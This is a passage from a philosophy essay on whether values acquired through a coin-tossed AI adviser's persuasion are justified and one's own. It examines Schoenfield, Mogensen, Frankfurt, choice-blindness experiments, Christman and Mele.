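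Elga's diagnosis fits someone who idly reflects that she might have been born in another century, but it fits Mara badly because the company told her something specific about one conversation. Joshua White himself argues that a belief isn't irrational just because a person's culture influenced it, even if she recognizes that influence. He also looks for a feature shared by all and only the troubling cases, but doesn't find one. Tests based on unreliability miss some of them, and a test for whether the belief had an appropriate cause picks out far too many beliefs. This supports the claim that contingency *alone* is harmless, but a particular contingency, like Mara's, might not be.

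Elga accepts that learning about an influence can give a person evidence that she has broken her own rules for reasoning, for example by giving her friends' opinions too much weight. Schoenfield's much more detailed defence of contingent beliefs depends on the same idea.

### Schoenfield's argument from permissive cases

In a *permissive case*, the same evidence rationally allows both a belief and its denial. Philosophers who deny that such cases exist accept Uniqueness, the principle that for any body of evidence and any claim, only one attitude to the claim is rational. Schoenfield rejects it. Palaeontologists have long disagreed about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems implausible that everyone on one side was irrational. Uniqueness also seems to require oddly exact facts. There would have to be some number of black ravens, say 28, that made it rational to believe that all ravens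 are black when 27 did not.

One could reply, using Alvin Goldman's point, that people rarely share all their evidence because everyone has had different experiences. Schoenfield answers that the unshared evidence would have to be relevant. If we count every small difference as relevant, we can no longer say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher who has visited more grocery stores in Ohio.

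Vavova explains rational disagreement by proposing that people have different *epistemic standards*, or ways of getting from evidence to beliefs that they expect to lead them to the truth. In her example, one person values explanatory power above simplicity and another values simplicity above explanatory power. They could accept different theories on the same evidence, and if both standards were rational, both beliefs would be rational too.

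Roger White objects that this makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence permits believing either p or its denial, studying it seems pointless, because you could take a pill that gives you one of the two beliefs at random and your belief would be rational either way. Schoenfield replies that you should refuse the pill. If it changed your belief but not your standards, you might end up with a belief that your standards count against. If it changed your standards too, it would replace ones you now trust with ones you trust less. You cannot prove that your standards are better without relying on them, but Schoenfield thinks believers in Uniqueness cannot prove this about theirs either.

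She then asks why irrelevant influences are ever worrying. In her case ZAPPER, you begin with no idea whether p is true and look at evidence that either entails p or entails its denial, so only one response is rational. You conclude that p. Then you learn that a scientist tossed a coin and zapped your brain so that you would seem to see a good argument for p if it landed heads, and a good argument against p if it landed tails. You should clearly lose confidence, and Schoenfield offers two principles that would explain why:

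- *Rational Independence*: suppose that, independently of your reasoning about p, you reasonably think that if you reasoned your way to p in your present circumstances, there would be a significant chance that your belief would not be *rational*. Then, if you do find yourself believing p because of that reasoning, you should significantly reduce your confidence.
- *Truth Independence*: the same, except that the worry is a significant chance that your belief would not be *true*.

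Both principles give the right answer in ZAPPER, because a zap could easily leave you with a belief that is irrational and false. They give different answers in a case she calls COMMUNITY. You grew up among religious people and believe in God after thinking about the arguments for a long time. You then learn that you find these arguments convincing only because of your community, and that if you had grown up elsewhere, you would have become an atheist on the same evidence.

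Your community has played the part of the scientist. But if the case is permissive, it gave you rational standards that support belief in God, while another community would have given you rational standards that support atheism. Your belief would have been rational either way, so Rational Independence gives you no reason to lose confidence. Truth Independence does give you a reason, because if you set your religious reasoning aside, you have no reason to think your upbringing led you to the right answer.

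So Schoenfield needs to show that Truth Independence is false. She imagines Caveman, a perfectly rational being who sits alone in a cave and considers the arguments about God, uninfluenced by drugs, zaps or communities. He concludes that God exists, but realises that someone else could rationally conclude the opposite from the same evidence, which makes this a permissive case. If he sets his reasoning aside, he is neutral about God, and knowing that his belief will be rational does not help him, because atheism would have been rational too. Under Truth Independence, he should therefore give up his belief, although nothing irrelevant influenced it. The principle would have the same effect in every permissive case, so there could not be any, and anyone who accepts that there are must reject the principle.

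This seriously challenges the calculation that brought Mara back to even odds, in which she set the arguments aside and asked how likely she was to be right. It less clearly refutes Vavova, whom Schoenfield counts as an opponent, because Vavova distinguishes between having reason to think you are mistaken and merely lacking reason to think you are not. One could hold that Mara has evidence that she is unreliable, since she knows that the process behind her belief would have produced the opposite belief just as easily. Caveman knows that somebody could rationally disagree with him, but not how often people who reason as he does are right about such things, so he may only lack evidence that he is reliable.

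Schoenfield could answer that the distinction disappears once Caveman is neutral about God, because each answer he might reach then seems as likely to be false as true, just as Mara's does. Whether Schoenfield is right depends on whether someone who knows nothing about a process's reliability should treat it like a coin toss. If so, Mara and Caveman are in the same position, and we have to choose between Truth Independence and permissive cases. If not, Caveman can keep his belief, but Mara has to be less sure of hers.

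### Why the argument does not protect an adult who talked to an adviser

Even if Schoenfield is right about Truth Independence, evidence of irrationality should still worry us. Vavova points out that such evidence can arise even in a permissive case, because a person can violate her own standards. Bias, poor memory or wishful thinking might lead someone who values consistency into contradictory beliefs, and learning about the bias would give her a reason to worry.

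Schoenfield accepts this, so she treats Cohen's story, which she calls SCHOOL, differently from COMMUNITY. The believer in COMMUNITY acquired her standards early and formed many of her other beliefs around them, so her religious beliefs are unlikely to conflict with the rest. Cohen already had standards when he arrived at Oxford as a graduate student. Those standards may have implied a particular view of the analytic/synthetic distinction, and Oxford may have led him to violate them without noticing. Schoenfield is therefore less certain that he is entitled to stay confident.

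Mara is much closer to the graduate student. She was an adult who already had her own ways of weighing moral considerations when she met the adviser, and she spent an hour with it, not several years at a university. She also differs from both of Schoenfield's characters in the evidence she has. The believer in COMMUNITY would have become an atheist on the *same* evidence, but Mara and Tails Mara heard different arguments, and each may have responded sensibly to the ones she heard. But since the company's message, Mara has known that there were also arguments for the other side. The important question now is what her standards imply about both sets of arguments.

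Her own standards may support one side. If so, one of the two conversations would have left her with a view that those standards count against, and she cannot tell whether it was the one she had. If her standards instead support staying undecided, both conversations would have made her too confident. Either way, she has reason to suspect that her confidence is irrational by her own standards, so she should reduce it even under Rational Independence.

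Mara might say instead that her old standards did not cover creating happy people, and that the adviser gave her new ones. She could then rely on Schoenfield's argument, as long as both sets of new standards were rational. But the adviser seems to have appealed to standards she already had, since it built its argument on what she already thought about a life of nothing but suffering.

Schoenfield recognises that the protection would be strange in any case. Suppose you are undecided about the analytic/synthetic distinction, and you know that studying at Oxford would rationally lead you to accept it and studying at Harvard would rationally lead you to reject it. You then get a letter saying that Oxford has admitted you and Harvard has not, so you know that you will rationally accept the distinction in a few years. Under Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, you should adopt a belief now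 if you know that you will later hold it rationally and without having lost any information. But it would be crazy to become convinced of a philosophical thesis by opening a letter.

Schoenfield's solution is to limit Reflection to future selves who share your current standards. An atheist need not defer to a priest about miracles just because the priest knows more about the Bible, since the priest weighs the evidence differently. Similarly, you need not defer to a future self whose standards Oxford has changed. In effect, she advises refusing a pill that would change your standards, but not being troubled if you learn that you have already taken one.

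This is not contradictory, because a person judges by different standards before and after taking the pill. But the second half of the advice is harder to follow if you remember the first. Unlike the believer in COMMUNITY, who never had adult standards by which she could have objected to her upbringing, Mara had standards by which she could have objected only a week ago. If the company had told her about the coin in advance, she would have had no reason to treat the conviction she was about to acquire as an expert's opinion. To be untroubled now, she has to trust the standards the adviser gave her over the ones she had when she consulted it.

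Schoenfield adds that a person may keep a belief in this way only if she recognises that the alternative is just as rational. Mara may accept this about Tails Mara, since thoughtful people disagree about whether creating happy people is good. But someone else might learn that the adviser that strengthened her conviction that slavery is wrong could also have argued her out of it. She probably thinks that nobody could rationally defend slavery, so she cannot appeal to a permissive case. She will need some other reason to think that the alternative conversation would have been the misleading one.

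### Whether the worry is only about disagreement

Roger White suspects that when contingency does give us a reason for doubt, it is really because other sensible people disagree with us. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, calls the unease we often feel on discovering that a belief depends on arbitrary features of our background "contingency anxiety". He defends a view similar to White's, the Disagreement Hypothesis, on which such discoveries, if they do undermine our beliefs, do so because disagreement is evidence against those beliefs.

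Roger White asks us to imagine that Oxford has the only graduate school of philosophy in the world. As Joshua White reports the argument, Cohen would then have no reason to doubt the analytic/synthetic distinction. In a second case, Harvard has its professors but no graduate students. According to Vavova, Roger White grants that Cohen should worry if he has good reason to think that students there would have rejected the distinction. Harvard has no former students to disagree with him, but its professors are intelligent and well informed, and they can make a strong case against the distinction. Roger White concludes that the worry is again about disagreement.

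Mara's opponent does not exist either, since the coin landed heads. The mere possibility of disagreement is no reason to doubt a belief, so Mogensen's view needs a way to pick out the missing opponents who matter. Vavova reports that he speaks of disagreement that is "arbitrarily absent", and she agrees that such disagreement can be evidence of error.

Suppose two equally good doctors work at a hospital, and a coin toss decides which one reads your scan. The first reads it and finds a tumour. You then learn that the second would have found nothing. You should be about as worried as if the second doctor had read the scan, because only the coin toss prevented him from disagreeing. Similarly, only a coin toss prevents Tails Mara from disagreeing with Mara, and she is as intelligent as Mara and cares about the same things.

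Mogensen also points out that if disagreement alone gives us reason to doubt, knowing about the arbitrary influence may seem to make no difference. Mara probably knew before she met the adviser that philosophers disagree about creating happy people, so it is unclear what relevant information the company gave her. Mogensen argues that his hypothesis can deal with this problem. One possible answer is that before the message, Mara could suppose that the people who disagreed with her had overlooked something that she and the adviser had noticed. Once she learns about the coin, she can no longer rely on this explanation, because Tails Mara would have thought the same about her.

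Vavova accepts that irrelevant influence and disagreement often go together, but denies that one explains the other. When two people add up the same figures and get different totals, the most likely explanation for their disagreement is that one of them made a simple slip. Irrelevant influences usually suggest a more systematic error, such as bias. She thinks both are kinds of evidence of error, and that noticing either can lead us to the other. We can also learn about an influence without hearing of any disagreement, for instance by reading psychological research or discovering that a dictator brainwashed us.

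Her best example is evolution. Suppose we discover that evolution gave us certain beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive, not because they are true. This might be worrying even if nobody would have disagreed with us had evolution gone differently, perhaps because no creatures capable of holding such beliefs would have evolved. Similarly, if the dictator brainwashed everyone, the fact that we all agree should not reassure us.

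A version of Mara's case without the coin makes the same point. Suppose the company's founder has always been certain that creating happy people is good, and the adviser argues for this in every conversation and convinces everyone. It would have been just as convincing if the founder had been wrong. All its users agree, but they still have reason to doubt what it told them. Mogensen could reply that their opponents are arbitrarily absent, because the founder might have held the opposite view. But the worry seems to remain even if someone in the founder's position would inevitably hold this view, whether or not it was true, so that no opponents are missing.

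Even if Mara had real opponents, treating her case as a disagreement would also misdescribe what she learns from them. When doctors examine a scan independently, each new opinion is some evidence about the tumour, and a large majority can settle the question. But if the company told Mara that it had tossed the coin for 1,000 people just like her, and that 520 now agree with her and 480 do not, she would learn only that the coin landed heads 520 times. Their opinions give her no evidence about who is right, and for the same reason she should have given her own opinion little weight.

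If Roger White and Mogensen are right, Mara still has to decide how to respond to disagreement. Schoenfield applies the same test to disagreement that she applies to irrelevant influences. Two friends who often split restaurant bills, and who have each been right half the time when they differed, should both lose confidence when they reach different totals, since at least one of them has reasoned badly. In a permissive case, two people who know that they are both rational may each keep their own view. Roger White cannot tell Mara that she is in such a case, because he denies that there are any. If only one response to all the arguments about happy people is rational, Mara and Tails Mara cannot both have reached it, and showing that the worry is about disagreement does not remove it.

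## The view that a value is one's own if one now endorses it

Mara could work out how confident to be in a value and still wonder whether it is hers. On the endorsement view, it is hers as long as she now accepts it on reflection, however she came to hold it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt was the view's best-known defender.

### Desires about desires

Frankfurt introduced his account in a 1971 paper, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as eat a cake. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have or not to have some first-order desire, as when a dieter wishes she did not want cake. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want the craving to make him take it. If he wanted that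 too, he would have a *second-order volition*. Sider, in *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*, explains a second-order volition as wanting a certain desire to be one's will, meaning the desire that actually produces one's action.

Frankfurt then compares addicts who have the same craving. One wants to take the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he gives in to the craving anyway, this unwilling addict can say that he is moved by "a force other than his own" (quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College). Another addict could not resist the craving either, but he is delighted with it and would try to revive it if it faded. His craving is his own because he endorses it. Frankfurt calls this *identifying* with a desire.

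Gary Watson, another American philosopher, soon objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the addict's own view if the craving does not. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, there is no obvious place to stop. Frankfurt's later paper "Identification and Wholeheartedness" compared the problem to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures twice could keep checking for ever, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that she would keep getting the same total. Similarly, a person can stop asking whether she approves of a desire once she has no unresolved conflict about it. She is then *wholehearted*. Frankfurt eventually described this as a kind of satisfaction, in which she has no inclination to change her attitudes. She does not need a further attitude approving of them, so the regress never starts.

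Frankfurt's idea of identification differs somewhat from approval. Holton (2009), in *Identification*, reads it as acceptance, which does not require endorsing the desire. A man might accept his vengefulness as part of who he is without thinking well of it. *Identification and Autonomy*, a dissertation on Frankfurt, argues that Frankfurt broadened the idea until it no longer picked out the desires that are really a person's own. This is less of a problem for Mara, who clearly identifies with her new value, since she has thought about it and approves of it.

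### Why the other adviser does not matter

Suppose that since the conversation Mara has started giving money to a charity that pays for fertility treatment. She wants her concern for future happy people to guide her giving, she doesn't want to lose that concern, and it fits well with the other things she cares about. On Frankfurt's view, that is enough to make it hers. None of these facts is about the coin, and they would all be the same if she had read the argument in a library or thought of it herself.

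Tails Mara gives her money to people who already exist and is just as content with her reasons, so her value is hers too. Because a value can be ill-founded and still be someone's own, the company's message can badly damage Mara's confidence in her value without making it any less hers.

The message could still have an indirect effect. If Mara reads it and begins to see her concern as something the company did to her, she may come to wish it gone. She would then resemble the unwilling addict, and the concern would no longer be hers. Someone else might read the same message and still endorse the value, which would remain her own. So on Frankfurt's view, learning about the coin can lead Mara to disown the value, but it cannot show that the value was never hers.

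Her answer to the justification question might also have this effect. If she concludes that she should be undecided about whether creating happy people is good, it is hard to see how she could still endorse the value wholeheartedly. Frankfurt could reply that caring about something is different from believing it is good, since people care wholeheartedly about football teams without thinking them especially worthwhile. But it would be odd to care in this way about the answer to a moral question.

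### When the adviser also produces the endorsement

The main objection to the endorsement view is that a persuasive adviser can produce the endorsement along with the value. Suppose the adviser also told Mara about people who cared about those not yet born, and she came to admire them. When she later asks herself whether she wants this concern to move her, she says yes, because she wants to be like them. If the coin had landed tails, the adviser would have told her about people who devoted themselves to their neighbours, and she would have wanted to be like them instead. The coin would therefore have determined both her first-order desire and her second-order volition.

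People usually endorse the values they are convinced of, so the adviser doesn't need to try to win Mara's endorsement. If it convinces her that happy lives are worth creating, she will be glad that she cares about creating them.

We can measure adviser dependence under this view by counting only the people who both hold the value and endorse it. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 people would hold the value after the adviser argued for it, and 30 would after it argued against it. If all of them would endorse the value, the dependence is still 0.5. If 20 of the 80 were too uneasy about the value to endorse it, but all of the 30 endorsed it, the dependence would fall to 0.3. Requiring endorsement therefore reduces the dependence only if the adviser leaves some of the people it convinces with doubts about their new value.

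How serious this objection is depends on whether endorsement is a sign that a value is one's own or is what makes it so. If it were only a sign, the objection would be very serious, because an adviser could get Mara to endorse a value that wasn't hers. But Frankfurt thinks that endorsing a value makes it one's own. He can therefore accept that each Mara's values are her own, just as either of two men she might have married would really have been her husband. His critics have to argue that he is wrong about what ownership is, and that an endorsement engineered by someone else cannot make a value hers.

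### Frankfurt's reply and what it costs

Frankfurt accepted this conclusion. In a 2002 reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, he granted that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character, and said that the person would then be morally responsible for actions that resulted from it. Circumstances we do not control shape all of us, and he thought it made no difference whether they were natural or part of somebody's plan.

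A good argument supports this view. Nobody can choose their first values, because they would need other values to choose them by. If people owned only the values whose origins they controlled, they would own none. But this shows only that people can own values without controlling where they came from. Some origins may still be worse than others, as John Christman and Alfred Mele hold in their historical accounts.

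Frankfurt did set limits on this view. In a 1975 paper he distinguished a person whom a manipulator controls from moment to moment from one who is given a stable character and then responds to the world for herself. In his reply to Fischer he added that a person's desires must be reasonably well integrated with the rest of her mind. Mara meets both conditions, since her adviser talked to her for an hour and then left her alone for a week. The case is harder when someone consults an adviser every morning and it settles her doubts before they can grow, since she may be satisfied with her values only because the adviser keeps her satisfied.

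Mara can also keep the value and blame the company. In a note to the 1971 paper, Frankfurt considers a willing addict whose addiction was deliberately caused by someone else. He says that both people may be fully, though not solely, responsible when the addict takes the drug. Likewise, the company may have wronged Mara by tossing a coin over her moral education without asking her, even if the value she gained is now her own.

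The drawback of Frankfurt's view is clearer in the case of Ines, whose conviction that cruelty to animals is wrong came from a surgeon's device. Suppose the device also makes her reflect on the conviction and approve of it wholeheartedly. If the device then stops influencing her and the conviction fits the rest of her character, Frankfurt has to say that it is hers. He also has to say that it would not be hers if a clumsier surgeon had implanted it but left her wishing it would go away. His view therefore implies that a manipulator can make a value more fully someone's own by manipulating her more thoroughly.

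Mara differs from the other woman in that her adviser gave her reasons and she was free to object to them. But this is a difference in how the two women acquired their values, which the endorsement view treats as irrelevant to whether those values are their own. A defender of Frankfurt therefore can't appeal to it without giving up the view.

### Defending answers that one never gave

These cases are imaginary, but psychologists have tested how readily real people will endorse a position they did not choose. In a *choice blindness* experiment, a participant makes a choice, and the experimenter secretly swaps it for the alternative, then asks the participant to explain why they chose it. The first such experiments used photographs of faces, and *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used moral opinions.

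Experimenters stopped 160 people in a park and gave each a clipboard with a questionnaire asking them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated topical issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper bearing some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that such surveillance ought to be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it ought to be permitted. The experimenter then asked each participant to read out and explain their answers to three statements, two of which had been reversed.

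Participants noticed 44 per cent of the reversals among the general principles and 50 per cent among the topical issues. These figures include cases in which they claimed only afterwards to have felt that something was wrong. 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when their original answer was stronger, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than others.

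The experimenters also gave transcripts of the explanations to three raters who did not know the original answers. 53 per cent of the participants argued, in at least one case, for the opposite of what they had first said, clearly enough for all three raters to agree. Nobody had given the participants any arguments, and Hall and colleagues point out that they were persuading themselves with their own.

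In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether people's attitudes stay changed after they accept altered answers as their own. They asked people at a Swedish university about political issues such as schools and the environment. Participants marked their answers on a line on a tablet, which then moved two of the marks to the opposite side of the midpoint. Half of the participants only had to confirm where their marks were, and the other half also had to explain them. Everyone rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. The first experiment had 140 participants, and the second, which repeated it, had 232. In each experiment, participants accepted about half of the altered answers.

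Some of their new ratings were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answers:

| Original answer | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and participant accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, and participant corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
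| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The top row overstates the effect, because people tended to accept alterations to answers they had been less sure of. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, since the tablet selected at random which to alter. On a 100-point scale, altering an answer moved later ratings by about 13 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. After a week, the differences were about 5 and 7 points. The differences after a week are modest, but participants had seen the false answer only once and had then gone back to their usual friends and newspapers.

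Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who also had to explain it moved about 1.5 times as far towards it at first, and almost twice as far after a week. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that arguing for a position helps to entrench it. They may be right, but people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the alterations, so the people who accepted them may have differed between the two groups. Across all the altered answers, having to explain made no statistically significant difference in either experiment.

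### What this means for endorsement

These results cast doubt on a simple test of ownership, on which a value is someone's own if she stands by it and can say why. Many participants passed such a test for positions they had rejected minutes earlier. So Mara's fluency in defending her view should not reassure her that it must be hers.

These experiments don't refute Frankfurt's own view, because he requires much more than a fluent defence. Nobody asked the participants whether they wanted these positions to guide their actions. In the second political experiment they talked for about a minute and a half on average, and a week later most of the answers they had accepted had moved back to the original side. This doesn't look like wholeheartedness. Unlike Mara, the participants also had a false belief about what they had said. Strandberg and colleagues think it was reasonable for them to infer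 their opinions from what looked like their own answers.

Whether the participants ever really held the new positions depends on how one interprets the experiments. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, distinguish two possibilities: the participants might have been mistaken about their choice, or their choice might have changed without their realising it, in which case they described it correctly. If they were mistaken, they were defending something they did not endorse. If a strip of glue led to a real change in their choice, and they then stood behind it wholeheartedly, Frankfurt would have to count the new choice as theirs.

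Later studies have mostly found the same effect, though it did not always last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, studied preferences for faces, and Strandberg and colleagues report that the change in preferences had gone after a week. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, extended the method to religious beliefs, such as whether there is life after death. In three studies, many participants endorsed and justified reversed versions of their answers, and their religious attitudes shifted towards those reversed answers. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to notice the reversals.

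Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that participants in such experiments are really blind. They asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two photographs, and swapped the chosen picture in 8 of 30 trials. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. But when the experimenters later explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, the participants picked out 84 per cent of the swapped ones and rarely picked any others. Their pupils had also widened during swaps they did not mention. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

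Some of the people in the park may also have noticed and said nothing. But they saw only two reversals, not eight, and few said they had noticed when the experimenters later asked increasingly pointed questions. Politeness also would not easily explain why political opinions were still different a week later, although people can talk themselves into a position they know they are only pretending to hold.

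If participants did notice, their explanations are even weaker evidence of endorsement. In the photograph experiment, eight of the ten people who never objected said they had noticed the swaps but had still given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. People can apparently give reasons for a choice they know they did not make.

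## The view that a value's history decides whose it is

On the historical view, a value is a person's own only if she acquired it in an acceptable way. Unlike Frankfurt, its defenders can say that Ines's conviction about cruelty to animals isn't hers, however warmly she approves of it, because the surgeon's device produced the approval too. In *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, Hyun (1999) defines authentic values as ones whose causal history is free of things like coercion and manipulation.

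Most people would agree that a surgeon's device is a bad source of values. Mara acquired hers in an hour of polite conversation, so on this view, whether they are her own depends on which histories are acceptable. The American philosophers John Christman and Alfred Mele disagree about which are.

### Christman's test

*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes Christman's original test, by which a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Nothing can have inhibited her reflection, which must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

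Mara followed the adviser's arguments closely and did not resist once it had answered her objections. The second half of the test applies to people who never noticed the change, and it depends on whether they would have resisted if they had seen what was happening. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgment of this kind, which were largely outside people's awareness.

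Christman later changed the test so that it concerns the person's attitude to the value, not to the process. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman says that a person is autonomous with respect to a trait if she would not feel deeply alienated from it on reflecting on how it developed. She might think her parents were too strict and still accept the character they gave her. But suppose a woman is devoted to revolutionary activities only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her, which she has forgotten. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question.

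For Christman, a person is alienated from a trait when she feels constricted by it, as if by an outside force, and wants to reject and change it. She can avoid alienation without the wholehearted approval that Frankfurt required, for example by accepting her inner conflicts with some irony. Christman also requires that her reflection be free of distorting factors, such as drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation that stops her from considering other ideas, or an education that gave her hardly any chance to raise questions.

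Since the company's message, Mara has been able to actually take this test. She might be annoyed with the company but still glad that she came across the argument about the suffering child, in which case the value is hers. Or she might feel that the company planted her concern for future people, and want to be rid of it. Frankfurt would say that the value stopped being hers at that point. On Christman's test, it was not hers even in the week before the message, when she was happy with it, because she would have rejected it if she had known its history.

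This makes ownership depend on how much a person minds being influenced. Two people could have the same conversation and read the same message, and only the more relaxed of them would own her new value. Christman could reply that each person is the right judge of which influences she can accept. But an adviser can affect how much she minds. Suppose Mara's adviser had remarked that everybody's values come from somewhere and only insecure people worry about it. If she believed this, she would be more likely to pass the test. We could call the remark a distorting factor, but Frankfurt said much the same thing, though without calling anybody insecure, and he was not manipulating anybody.

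Critics also complain that the test is too easy to pass. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, points out that Christman sometimes writes of alienation and sometimes of *deep* alienation. If only deep alienation counts, a person can have serious reservations about a value and still own it. If milder forms count too, the test becomes about as demanding as the wholeheartedness it was meant to replace. Mara may well fall in between, a little uneasy about her value but not wanting to get rid of it. *The Politics of Persons*, a review of Christman's 2009 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that someone who had never asked how she ought to live could pass, as long as she would not be alienated if she did ask. The reviewer thinks autonomy requires some actual reflection. Mara has done some, so this objection does not affect her.

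### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known case comes from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful thought she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what Ann values, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values overnight and erase any that compete with them. Beth wakes up eager to get to the office. If she reflects on her new values, she approves of them just as Ann approves of hers.

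Mele thinks that Ann's values are her own and Beth's new ones are not. If so, ownership cannot depend only on a person's present state of mind, because the two women's minds are now the same in the relevant respects. Weimer (2009) agrees in *Beyond History*, and suspects that Christman's test will have trouble with such pairs because a person's reaction to her history comes from the mind she has now. The brainwashers put Beth's new values at the centre of that mind. If she learned what the dean had done, she might judge it by whether it helped her philosophy, and decide that he had done her a favour.

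On Mele's own account, as Weimer explains it, a value is not authentically a person's own if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and, as a result, is practically unable to shed it. These capacities include assessing and revising her values rationally, and identifying with values after informed, critical reflection. The brainwashers bypassed these capacities, but the dean's earlier attempts to persuade Beth did not, so if they had succeeded, her devotion to philosophy could have been her own. Mara's adviser did roughly what the dean tried first, but did it much better.

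Mara can also shed her value. She can ask the adviser to argue the other side whenever she likes, and the susceptibility that makes her adviser dependence high also makes her more likely to change her mind again.

Mara did not work out her value for herself. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, is reluctant to require that a person's history contain anything of this kind, at least for moral responsibility. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values, any of which she can shed. If such a being is possible, she might own her values and be responsible for acting on them as soon as she exists, although she has no past. Mele therefore requires only that a person's history not contain certain kinds of manipulation. If ownership works the same way, anyone who says that Mara's value is not hers has to find something wrong with the conversation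 she had.

Not everyone trusts the verdicts these stories prompt. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) discusses another of Mele's cases, in which manipulators turn a woman into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that it would be reasonable to blame her if she then maliciously injured somebody, because she would be acting from real ill will, wherever it came from. He may be right about blame, but the victim could resent her and still think the ill will was more the manipulators' than hers, so the case doesn't settle the ownership question.

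### What happened and what would have happened

The company's message is mostly about a conversation Mara never had. A historical test could cover only the hour she spent with the adviser, or also what the adviser would have done if the coin had landed tails.

Weimer classes Christman's later test as counterfactual because it depends on how a person *would* react to her history. But that history is her real one, so the other conversation matters only if it belongs in a proper description of how she acquired her value. In Christman's 2009 version, which Quante quotes, she must consider the processes behind her value "adequately described", and a description without the coin would omit the fact she would probably most want to know. The other conversation can therefore matter under Christman's test, but only if it would alienate her from her value. On Mele's account, it matters only if it shows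 that the real conversation bypassed her judgment.

A value can have a good actual history and still have high adviser dependence. Suppose Noor wants to know whether she owes more to poor people in her own country than to poorer people abroad. Her adviser tells her from the start which side it will argue. It recommends books by its opponents, never flatters her and urges her to take her time. She spends a month reading and arguing with friends, changes her mind twice, and concludes that she owes her compatriots nothing extra. Few people have acquired a value in a better way. But suppose that, of 100 people like her, 90 would reach this view if the adviser argued for it, and only 15 if an equally scrupulous adviser argued against it. Her dependence is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. Nobody deceived her, but the adviser decided which book she read first and which objections got the longest answers, and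 the effects of such choices accumulated over the month.

A value can also have a terrible history and no dependence on the adviser. Otto's adviser tells him that his friends despise him for eating meat, and keeps at it until three in the morning, when he breaks down and becomes a vegetarian. If it had bullied him the same way to keep eating meat, he would have become a vegetarian out of spite. He ends up with the same value whichever side the adviser takes, so his dependence is 0. Yet if one of these two people has a value that isn't really their own, it is surely Otto.

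A variation on Mele's story makes a similar point. Suppose the dean keeps the brainwashers ready to step in if Ann ever loses interest in philosophy, but she never does. Ann could not have ended up with different priorities, but her devotion to philosophy is as much her own as it was in the original story, because the brainwashers never touched her.

But Mara's other conversation, unlike the waiting brainwashers, shows how little her own judgment did to settle which view she reached. The members of a committee might read the papers, ask sensible questions and vote freely, yet always approve what their chairman proposes. If they would have approved the opposite proposals just as readily, the chairman is in charge. Autonomy means governing oneself, so we could say that Mara did not govern herself on this question, even though nothing went wrong in the conversation.

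I think this objection shows less than it seems to.

Mara is more like a committee that would approve either of two reasonable budgets than one that would approve anything. If the adviser had argued that a life of nothing but suffering is worth creating, she would presumably have refused to agree. Her existing values ruled out many answers but left at least two, and the side the adviser argued for decided between them. So she did little to choose this answer over its rival, but it could still be hers, just as people's native language is considered theirs even though they did even less to choose it.

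### The argument from upbringing

People don't choose their parents or first teachers either, and these can affect a person's values as much as Mara's adviser affected hers. If we measured dependence on a family the way we measure adviser dependence, the figure for the faiths of Cohen's separated twins would be close to 1. If a figure that high means Mara's value isn't hers, then the twins' faiths aren't theirs, and neither are many of the values people get from their families.

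This is hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy says that any plausible account of *basic* autonomy must count most adults as autonomous, unless they have debilitating pathologies or live under oppressive conditions. One reason is that autonomy protects people from others who would like to run their lives. If most adults own their values even though those values depend heavily on their upbringing, heavy dependence alone cannot show that a value is not one's own. We can call this the *parity argument*.

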